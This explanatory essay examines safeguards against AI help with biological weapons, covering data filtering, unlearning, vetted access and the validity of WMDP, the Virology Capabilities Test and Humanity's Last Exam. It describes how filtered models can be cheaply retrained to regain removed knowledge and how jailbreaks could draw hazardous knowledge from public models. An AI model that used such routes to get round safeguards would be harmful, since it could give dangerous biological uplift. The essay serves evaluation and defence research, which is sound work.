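Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. The team points out that this matters less than it may seem, because anyone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it themselves. That is fair for a single fact, but less so if the user needs help understanding the paper. Circuit breaking, which works on activations much as RMU does, made models worse at using such text, so it complements filtering, though no combination of defenses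 withstood every attack the team tried.

In another experiment, the team added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the errors to crowd out the facts. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and some of the false documents raised the scores of filtered models. The team suspected that the models had learned enough biological vocabulary from these documents to guess better.

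The models in these experiments were weak to begin with, and far less capable than the best models of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, a score that Zephyr-7B had easily beaten a year earlier.

Filters also make mistakes that are hard to predict. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic chose the filter that modestly lowered a model's WMDP score. They compared six ways of recognizing harmful documents. The most accurate in their tests was a large model given written instructions, but when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and real web pages apparently differ enough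 to change how well a classifier works.

### Newer filtering experiments

Three studies from 2026 looked at whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small contain too little knowledge of weapons for such a test, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

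The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognize it.

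Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the tokens removed needed 13 times as much further training to regain medical knowledge as a model that had gone through RMU. A model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. This is much less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The two studies differ in model size, subject and the unlearning method they compared, so they don't contradict each other, but the tenfold figure may not hold in general.

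*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines filtering in models that read protein sequences instead of text. Developers often publish the weights of such models, and their usual safeguard has been to leave viral proteins out of the training data. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and had more effect on larger models. However, most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference on one of the main tests.

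Undoing the filter on the largest model cost at most $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Ten thousand steps of training is cheap on modern chips.

O'Brien and colleagues had largely conceded this point. They wrote that someone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands, and that the real obstacle may be collecting good training text. WMDP and its papers were expensive to put together, and truly hazardous material would presumably be harder to find. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, or of what quality. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has both the text and the skill to use it.

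O'Brien has since said, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that filtering alone is not enough to make models with public weights safe, and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution. It is hard for outsiders to know how much companies rely on it. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data for a model whose weights it published in 2025. But Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large developers reveal almost nothing about how they filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising, especially for broad areas of knowledge, but costly and prone to errors on very large datasets.

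### Giving the full model to vetted users

Filtering and unlearning both remove knowledge that some people need. A virologist has little use for a model that guesses at virology questions, and someone who defends computer networks has to understand attacks. Li and colleagues therefore proposed that developers keep two versions of a model. The public would get the unlearned version, and approved users like these would access the original through the developer's servers.

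This takes little compute with unlearning, because the developer already has the original model and RMU needs only a few hundred training steps. Filtering requires the developer to train a second model from scratch, which would cost far too much for the largest models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get the benefits of filtering from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each dual-use field. When the training data contains a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only about half the time. Most of the specialized knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can switch off or delete. The team used four modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized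 code. Since each module can be on or off, one model has 16 possible versions.

In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering and took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models. It also worked better than filtering when some data was unlabeled. With only half of the documents labeled, filtered models still learned as much about the forbidden fields as an ordinary model does in 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had already found a similar advantage for a related method that confined biology to a removable part of a model trained on Wikipedia.

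Roland and colleagues tested GRAM's resistance to further training with only about half a million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, so it might not hold up against a more determined attacker. They also measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, calls the results preliminary and says that no Claude model uses the method.

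O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for filtered models that stay on a company's servers. Such a model can still use documents it is given, so the developer could connect it to a library of dual-use papers only when a trusted user logs in.

Developers have adopted the idea of separate access, though mostly without the unlearning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organizations can use the company's strongest model for cybersecurity and biology research. OpenAI opened a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to more vetted developers and US government partners in May 2026, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access for cybersecurity only to vetted security researchers and partners. For everyone else, Anthropic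 says, companies rely on refusal training and on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The public versions may therefore still contain the hazardous knowledge, and a jailbreak could bring it out. Li and colleagues gave this risk as their reason for unlearning.

Their proposal also depends on vetting customers well. Banks face a similar problem, known as "know your customer", but a developer would have to check customers' intentions as well as their identities, and intentions are much harder to verify. Someone who steals an approved account gets the full model, however thorough the unlearning was in the public one. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't vet anyone, so it would have to remove the knowledge before release, with a method that withstands further training.

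## What a WMDP score does and does not show

Researchers working on unlearning and filtering judge their methods largely by whether the WMDP score falls, so their results are only as reliable as the score. The score is a poor measure of danger if a model can do well on the published questions and badly on the more dangerous material those questions stand in for, or the reverse.

### The 122 withheld questions

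Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge, using the 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. The one model they tested, Zephyr-7B, did about as well on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. They also cite the experiment as evidence that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use", although it did not test malicious use.

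The result is somewhat informative. If the withheld questions had required knowledge that small models lack, Zephyr would have scored about 25% on them from the start.

But with so few questions, "about as well" is imprecise. The standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves a score, is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 122 questions, that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 122) = 0.044, or 4.4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or roughly 9 points either way. A model that scored 60% on the withheld set might therefore have a true accuracy of 52% or 68% on questions of that kind.

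One model measured at two points is also weak evidence for a correlation, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly. RMU is an imprecise way to get the second point, because it also pushed Zephyr's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions down to about chance. An ordinary student quiz would therefore have passed this check almost as well as WMDP did.

A better check would be to test twenty or thirty unaltered models on the withheld questions and see whether WMDP predicts their scores better than MMLU does. Li and colleagues report no such comparison. Even this check would be limited, because the withheld questions were originally candidates for WMDP. They came from the same writing process and have the same format, so a flaw in the format could raise both scores.

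### Right answers without the question

Suppose a question asks why dough rises and offers these options: (A) the water freezes, (B) the flour dissolves, (C) yeast ferments the sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps, and (D) the salt expands. Most people would pick C even without seeing the question. A correct option often needs more words than a wrong one because it has to be precise.

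The answer options in WMDP's biology questions can give away the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so memorization is unlikely to explain its score.

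All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 180 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so they were probably picking up many of the same cues.

The team made two harder versions of the test. The first drops the 405 questions and keeps the remaining 868. In the second, a "cloze" version, the model never sees the options together. The researcher gives the model the question with one answer at a time, measures the probability it assigns to each answer, adjusts for length and counts the most probable answer as its choice. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the cloze version leaves them out and has 1,076 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models the team trained, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which the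 strict filter had removed dual-use biology.

| Version of the biology test | Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3 | 49.1 |
| The rest | 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 |
| Cloze | 1,076 | 36.3 | 24.4 |

Corrected for guessing, the unfiltered model scores 37% on the original test, 24% without the 405 questions and 15% on the cloze version. These scores vary widely for one model on one subject, and none is simply the right one. Dropping every question that three models got right also drops questions that were merely easy. The cloze version underestimates the knowledge of a model that knows a fact but would word it differently.

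The filtered model's results suggest that the 405 questions aren't all giveaways. Removing virology papers from the training data doesn't change which option is longest, so it shouldn't lower the score on pure giveaways. But the score on these questions fell by 24 points, far more than on the rest. Someone who knows biology can often answer them by recognizing the one true statement among four. Still, the filtered model got 49% of them right, about twice what blind guessing would get, even though it had read little about the subject.

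The filtered model might have done worse only because filtering had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Each gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

After RMU, the three models in the WMDP paper scored between 31% and 34% in biology, well below the 46% that always picking the longest option would earn. A model that had never studied the subject would probably score higher, as the filtered model did with 40%. So a score close to 25% may mean that the model can no longer process the question properly, which fits the earlier evidence that RMU scrambles activations.

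### What WMDP adds to a test of general ability

Models that do well on WMDP tend to do well on other benchmarks too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the strength of this correlation. The title is the team's term for passing off ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and several, including Hendrycks, had also worked on WMDP.

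They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, in subjects from school mathematics to medicine. They computed the weighted combination of these scores that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%, and treated it as each model's general ability. Then they ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

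For WMDP they flipped the scoring, so that a model with more wrong answers counted as safer. The flipped score's correlation with model capability was −87.5% for biology, −86.0% for cybersecurity and −81.1% for chemistry, so more capable models tended to get more WMDP questions right. Training compute had an even stronger correlation with the biology score, at −91.1%.

The 12 ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, but single tests are noisier than a combined score. A fairer comparison is GPQA, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which correlated with general ability at 77.7%. WMDP's biology questions followed general ability more closely than this ordinary science test did. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two rankings have in common. For biology that share is about 77%, which leaves less than a quarter for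 everything else, including luck.

These models were from 2024 and ranged from very small to fairly large. Over such a wide range, scores on almost any two tests will correlate, just as height and reading ability do in a school with children aged five to eighteen. The correlation would probably be lower among only the strongest models.

Ren and colleagues correctly concluded that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because a developer who just trains a bigger model will look worse on it. Developers therefore can't easily use the test to make themselves look good, but this doesn't show whether WMDP measures anything about weapons that a general test would miss.

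They have a better reply, that the danger can be real even if it grows along with a model's other abilities. But because the two grow together, a WMDP score adds little information about an ordinary model whose general scores are already known.

WMDP adds the most information when someone has deliberately broken the link between a model's general ability and its hazardous knowledge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored nearly the same as the unfiltered one on general tests but lower on WMDP. A model with extra training in virology might score higher on WMDP with little change on general tests. But scores are also easiest to misread for altered models, so WMDP is informative about them only alongside other checks, such as trying to retrain the model on the removed knowledge.

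### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the widest published comparison. The lab tested 18 models in July 2025, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Biology scores ranged from 71.6% to 87.7% and chemistry scores from 53.2% to 79.4%. The table shows scores for some of the models alongside their results on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail.

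| | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | 43.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 53.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 79.4 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 20.9 |
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 71.8 | 45.1 |

Shanghai AI Lab stresses that every model beat the experts on WMDP, and infers that hazardous knowledge could be readily accessible to attackers of all skill levels. The expert scores are weak evidence for this. Each is based on two people working without reference material, and the biologists scored only about 14 points higher than they would have by always picking the longest option. Even the small model Zephyr-7B would have beaten the experts in both subjects, so models had already reached this level before WMDP was published.

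The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B, which beats the experts by 11 points in WMDP biology but finds the mistake in a protocol 2.3% of the time, against 38.4% for people with laboratory experience. Recognizing a fact among four options is evidently a different skill from noticing what is wrong with an experiment, and noticing errors seems closer to what a struggling beginner would need.

The biology part is close to saturation. Of the 21 results, 16 lie between 80% and 88%, and GPT-4 had already scored 82% in early 2024, when it had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-4o and o4-mini are two points apart on WMDP but 30 points apart on BioLP-Bench.

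The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. One question, which O'Brien and colleagues reprint, asks why historians struggle to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. The official answer is the lack of reliable data. Another option, that ancient reports are distant in time and colored by polemic, sounds just as true, and a third is that both are correct, so a well-informed model could easily miss the official answer.

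Chemistry scores still separate models, with a spread of 26 points. Chemistry also seems to depend more on reasoning than biology does. In the three models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, it raised chemistry scores by three to seven points and biology scores by less than two.

The best models are now well ahead of those from 2025, so the biology questions probably separate current models even less. Reflection, an American AI company, seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 for the company's first model with public weights, uses WMDP's 408 chemistry questions but relies on four newer tests from SecureBio for biological knowledge. Reflection warns that high accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions does not show operational capability, meaning the ability to help carry out an attack.

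Reflection had some evidence from biology for this kind of caution. Beam scored 61% on a SecureBio test of laboratory work with human pathogens, where 31% is better than the typical expert. The company then gave ten people without a science background five hours to use Beam to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. An expert grader gave nine of the ten plans zero points. Ten other people used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had scored 60% on the same test. Eight of them also got zero, and one got 56. The trial was far too small to rank the models, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. But it suggests that a novice may get little out of a model that outscores specialists.

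Reflection rates Beam's risk by how much the model adds to the risk from comparable public models. That is reasonable, but on a saturated test a new model will nearly always appear to add little risk, because every new model scores about the same as the last.

### When a model refuses

The developers mostly warn about high scores. A low score can also mislead, because a model that refuses to answer usually gets no credit, even if it knows the answer.

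Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions but refuses a random 30% of the questions. Counting refusals as wrong, it scores 56% (80% of the remaining 70%). A model that never refuses but knows only 56% of the answers gets the same score. The two are equally unhelpful to an attacker as tested, but after a successful jailbreak the first is much more useful.

Refusals matter less under the original scoring procedure than when models write out their answers, as most now do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts refusals as wrong answers on its biology tests. For one test, it reports that Beam refused 4.9% of the questions and got 37.9% right overall. Leaving out the refusals raises the score to about 40% (37.9 / 95.1).

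The higher score, which leaves out refusals, isn't necessarily the better measure. A model probably refuses the questions that sound most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. If two models refuse different questions, their scores are also based on different sets of questions. The safest practice is to publish the raw score, the score without refusals and the refusal rate together.

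Shanghai AI Lab separately measured how often models refused requests for dangerous biological help. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4% on WMDP biology and refused 12.8% of these requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 87.1% and refused 95.6%. The two models look almost equally dangerous on WMDP, but an ordinary user would get far more dangerous help from DeepSeek-V3.

The lab reports only accuracy for WMDP itself, which leaves at least one result unexplained. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% in chemistry. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 64.7%, despite doing better on general science questions. Claude Sonnet 4 may have refused some of the chemistry questions, or it may have learned less of the material in training. Only the second explanation would make it less useful to someone with a working jailbreak.

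## How the Virology Capabilities Test was built and what it found

Llama 3.1 8B beat human experts on WMDP's biology questions but almost never found the mistake in a faulty laboratory protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this kind of troubleshooting. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph or microscope image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

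In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the test's authors, described the typical question to Chow. Someone has been growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell, under certain conditions and for a certain time. Something has gone wrong, and they want to know the most likely cause. Search engines work poorly for this because they can find pages about the virus and pages about the cells, but the answer depends on the combination.

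In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott present the test as a reply to people who doubt that a high WMDP score has any practical meaning because WMDP focuses on theory. The reply is partial because the model still only answers questions about laboratory work.

### Writing and checking the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research behind them. The average was just under six years. Some joined after an email, but the project was hard to explain that way, and many signed up after talking to the team at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. In all, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. (AI Frontiers gives the number of experts as 57, perhaps because it counts them differently.)

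Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and neither they nor the writers knew who the others were. Finally, non-experts tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. The whole process eliminated more than a third of the original questions and left 322, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, which any biology laboratory uses, and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. It has since built separate tests for some neighboring areas, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test for general methods and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test for a few pathogens of special concern.

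The virology test measures whether a model can give advice that normally takes years of training to give. Everything in the test is standard practice in beneficial research, and SecureBio says it doesn't measure hazard directly. The assumption is that a model that can give this kind of advice for harmless work can also give it for harmful work.

### How a response is marked

An invented question about baker's yeast shows the format. A baker stirs dried yeast and a spoonful of sugar into a cup of water at 65°C. After fifteen minutes, no foam has formed, and a photograph shows a flat, cloudy liquid. Yeast from the same packet worked yesterday. Which of these statements are correct?

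- A. The water was probably hot enough to kill the yeast.
- B. The yeast needs more light.
- C. Trying again with yeast from the same packet in water at 38°C would be a useful check.
- D. More sugar would probably get this cup foaming.
- E. The cloudiness does not show that the yeast is alive.

The right response is A, C and E. Someone who picks only A and C gets no credit, even though they have understood the problem and know what to do about it. Someone who adds D to the right response gets no credit either. A real question would also have to be harder to look up than this one.

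*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the real questions have between 4 and 10 statements, any number of which may be true. With five statements there are 2⁵ = 32 possible responses, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. Guessing would score about 25% on WMDP, but reaching 25% on this test takes real knowledge, or at least skill at spotting clues in the wording.

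Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure called edit distance, the number of statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. The baker who picked A and C has an edit distance of one. Published comparisons of models usually give only the strict score.

### Virologists against models

To get a human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions on the methods they said they knew best. According to AI Frontiers, the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they received. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, say the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

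The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the results came out in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Each virologist answered only some of the 322 questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each of them on just the questions that person had answered. The model outscored 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75%.

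SecureBio's summary doesn't say how many virologists took the test, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If there were 40, only two or three did better than o3. Each person's score is also noisy if it rests on few questions. If a virologist can answer 22% of such questions in the long run and is asked 20, their score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

The models' scores are more precise. The standard error for o3 is √(0.438 × 0.562 / 322), or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5 points. Its lead of almost 22 points over the average virologist is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The gap of about 6 points between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain, but it is more certain than their separate margins would imply because both models answered the same questions. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*,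 an independent evaluation of 27 models, used only the text questions and also found that o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

SecureBio had expected the virologists to outscore the models. When it tested older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, also scored higher than the median virologist. A model of that standard had therefore been publicly available for more than a year before the results came out.

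### Scores since 2025

| Model | Date | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 26.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61 |

The first score in the table comes from Chow, and the rest come from SecureBio, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio published the latest result on December 2, 2026. It is for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, and it excludes refused questions. This model shares the top of SecureBio's chart with Claude Opus 5.5, far above the expert baseline, which is now 21.6%.

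By the spring of 2026, the human comparison had stopped being useful for the best models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, also tested with its biology filter off, outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. Once models outscore every expert, the percentage of experts beaten can't show whether one model is much stronger than another, though the raw score still can for now.

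SecureBio reports a GPT-5.5 score of 52.0% with a margin of 0.3 points. Having only 322 questions gives a margin of 5 points, so the 0.3 presumably describes how much the score varies when the model repeats the test. That smaller margin is right for judging whether GPT-5.5 beats an older model on these questions, but much too small for estimating how well it would do on virology problems in general.

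Scores from different sources may not be comparable. SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with the same settings, but developers sometimes use only part of the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the 101 text questions and finds an open model roughly level with the experts, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. A model that reads well but interprets microscope images poorly would score higher on these questions than on the full test.

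### What "better than experts" means

A score of 22.1% seems very low for people answering questions about their own specialities, partly because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. If every question has seven statements, the middle of the range, and a person judges each one correctly with independent probability *p*, the chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁷. The virologists' 22.1% then corresponds to a *p* of about 81%, and o3's 43.8% to about 89%. These figures are rough, since real judgments aren't independent, but they suggest that the virologists knew a good deal and that calling o3 "twice as good" reflects the strict marking as much as the model's ability. Publishing the share of single statements that each side judged correctly, or their edit distances, would show how much of the gap is due to the marking.

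The questions are also designed to be hard. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with ordinary web search scored 5.1% on a sample of the questions, close to blind guessing. Experts averaged 22.2%, so knowledge of virology clearly helps on this test.

Difficulty and strict marking can explain why the experts scored low, but not why o3 did better, since o3 faced the same difficulty and marking.

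The way SecureBio selected the questions may partly explain why the models outscored the virologists. It removed questions that people could answer by searching the web, but its account mentions no similar step for questions that a model could answer. If the solution to a problem is scattered across a dozen papers and an old forum thread, a non-expert will probably miss it, and the question stays in. A model trained on all of those sources has its largest advantage on such questions. To check this, SecureBio could give the experts and the models the questions it dropped only because searchers could answer them. If the virologists matched the models on those questions, the selection would account for some of the gap.

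SecureBio's explanation is that virology is too broad for one person to master. A few virologists agreed on each official answer, and individual experts were worse than expected at predicting that consensus. Models are trained on the writing of many specialists, so their answers come closer to it. SecureBio compares this to the wisdom of the crowd.

That makes the ban on consulting colleagues important. A virologist whose cells keep dying will usually show the pictures to others in the laboratory, some of whom have used the technique for twenty years. In March 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to study how groups of experts do on the test, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. If groups scored around 50%, o3 would look more like a substitute for helpful colleagues than a scientist better than any human. That might still worry people who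 study misuse, since an attacker working alone has no colleagues to ask.

The official answers may also be wrong, or at least disputed. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it didn't assume that the models were at fault. Donoughe, a co-author of the test, writes in his July 2026 farewell essay, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree with one another, even on supposedly uncontroversial subjects. If so, some virologists may have lost marks for holding a reasonable minority view.

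Although some answers are disputed, a well-informed reader can probably reach most of them. Models couldn't match the key exactly on 61% of the questions if it were mostly a matter of opinion, unless they were using clues in the wording, as they can on WMDP. But GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on the updated version of the test, which is more resistant to such shortcuts. The remaining answers are harder to judge. A new panel of virologists could answer the questions independently to show where experts disagree, and a laboratory could settle some questions by running the experiment.

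The best-supported result is that, by 2025, a model agreed with small groups of virologists about how to fix an experiment more often than a single virologist working alone for up to half an hour did. "Better than experts" is a fair summary of that result, but it is a poor description of how the model and a virologist would compare over a month in a laboratory.

### Why good advice is not the same as doing the work

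Before the model sees a problem in the test, an expert has noticed that the experiment failed, decided which details matter, taken a clear picture and written it all down. The statements then give the model a set of explanations to consider. A beginner may not know that anything has gone wrong until much later, and when describing the problem may leave out the crucial detail, such as how long the cells sat on the bench, because nobody has told them it matters.

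The exchange also ends after one answer, which Bryce Cai of SecureBio lists among the test's limits in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. In practice the first suggestion often fails, and the person has to come back with new observations. Real help could be better than the score suggests, because the model can ask for missing information, or worse, if an early mistake leads a beginner to spend a week on the wrong approach.

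Someone still has to carry out the advice. A person can know that dough should be soft but not sticky and still get it wrong because they've never felt the right dough. Laboratory work involves many steps like this, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy or moving a tiny amount of liquid without contaminating it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague reviewed a 2025 laboratory trial. They agree that text can take a beginner only so far, but they also found that the models often gave wrong advice. That finding raises doubts about the test, since models of that generation were already outscoring virologists on it.

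Another objection is that only someone with considerable training could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists expect people to stay stuck without an experienced guide. This is plausible, but the test includes no beginners, so it doesn't show how they learn. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

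### Who may see the questions

Anyone can download WMDP, but access to the virology test is restricted. The Frontier Model Forum says safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety can obtain the virology test, and SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers.

One good reason to keep the questions private is that published questions end up on the internet, where people can look them up and models can learn them in training. Some participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and another public test posted in full online. The team ended its data collection on Humanity's Last Exam early. The virology test's answer key also contains expert advice on dual-use methods, and SecureBio thinks such advice should not be freely available from a chatbot.

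But keeping the questions secret makes the test harder for outsiders to check. O'Brien and colleagues could find the giveaways in WMDP's answer options only because they had the questions. Far fewer people can look for similar faults in the virology test, and everyone else has to rely on SecureBio's own checks.

### Who should get the help

SecureBio recommends treating the ability to give expert troubleshooting advice as a dual-use technology in its own right. It argues that publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, but that legitimate researchers and institutions should still be able to get it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* adds that developers could use know-your-customer checks to limit access to people at institutions with proper safety procedures.

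Hendrycks and Hiscott propose that companies turn filters on by default for every new account and remove them for researchers who get in touch and show that their work is beneficial. They also propose keeping AI agents with expert virology skills away from unvetted users, because an agent can carry out steps itself instead of explaining them. And they want measures such as DNA screening at cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers.

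The Virology Capabilities Test paper bases its case for urgency on the bold claim that public models with the skills it measures raise biological risk by orders of magnitude. The reasoning is that only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programs, whereas hundreds of millions use language models. The test supports this only in part, because it shows that a great many people can get good advice but not how many of them could use it. Most of those who could would not want to hurt anyone.

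Still, even a small fraction of users could matter. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users could turn the advice into skills comparable to a trained virologist's, that would be 10,000 people, more than thirty times a starting group of 300. If the fraction is one in ten million, it would be ten people, and the models would have changed very little. The case for restricting access depends heavily on this fraction, which a question-and-answer test can't measure.

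Restrictions also hinder honest researchers, although in 2025 the effect may have been small. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether a model that matched their own performance would help them in the laboratory, and almost all expected it to make them much more productive. But all of them said they did not use language models in their work at the time.

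## How Humanity's Last Exam is built, graded and disputed

SecureBio removed questions from its virology test if people could answer them by searching the web, whereas Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that AI models could already answer. This filter guaranteed that scores would start low, and the best models of early 2025 almost completely failed the exam. It probably also raised the share of questions with wrong official answers.

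### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each contributor had to supply an answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. The two organizations offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

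Each question had to have one clear answer that experts in the field would accept and that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research. Most questions require graduate-level training or very specific knowledge, such as a historical detail or a local custom.

The rules banned open-ended questions, matters of opinion and any content related to weapons of mass destruction. Excluding weapons content made it much safer to publish the questions with their answers. It also means that a model could get full marks without being able to answer questions about such weapons.

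*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* includes a sample question about hummingbirds, which have a pair of small oval bones embedded in a sheet of tendon near the tail. It asks how many paired tendons each bone supports. Even an ornithologist might have no idea without having dissected the right muscle. The makers wanted many of the mathematics questions to test deep reasoning more than recall.

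Before submitting a text question, contributors had to test it on six leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of OpenAI's o1. Two of the o1 versions couldn't read images, so contributors tested questions with images on the other four models. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since those had five or more options.

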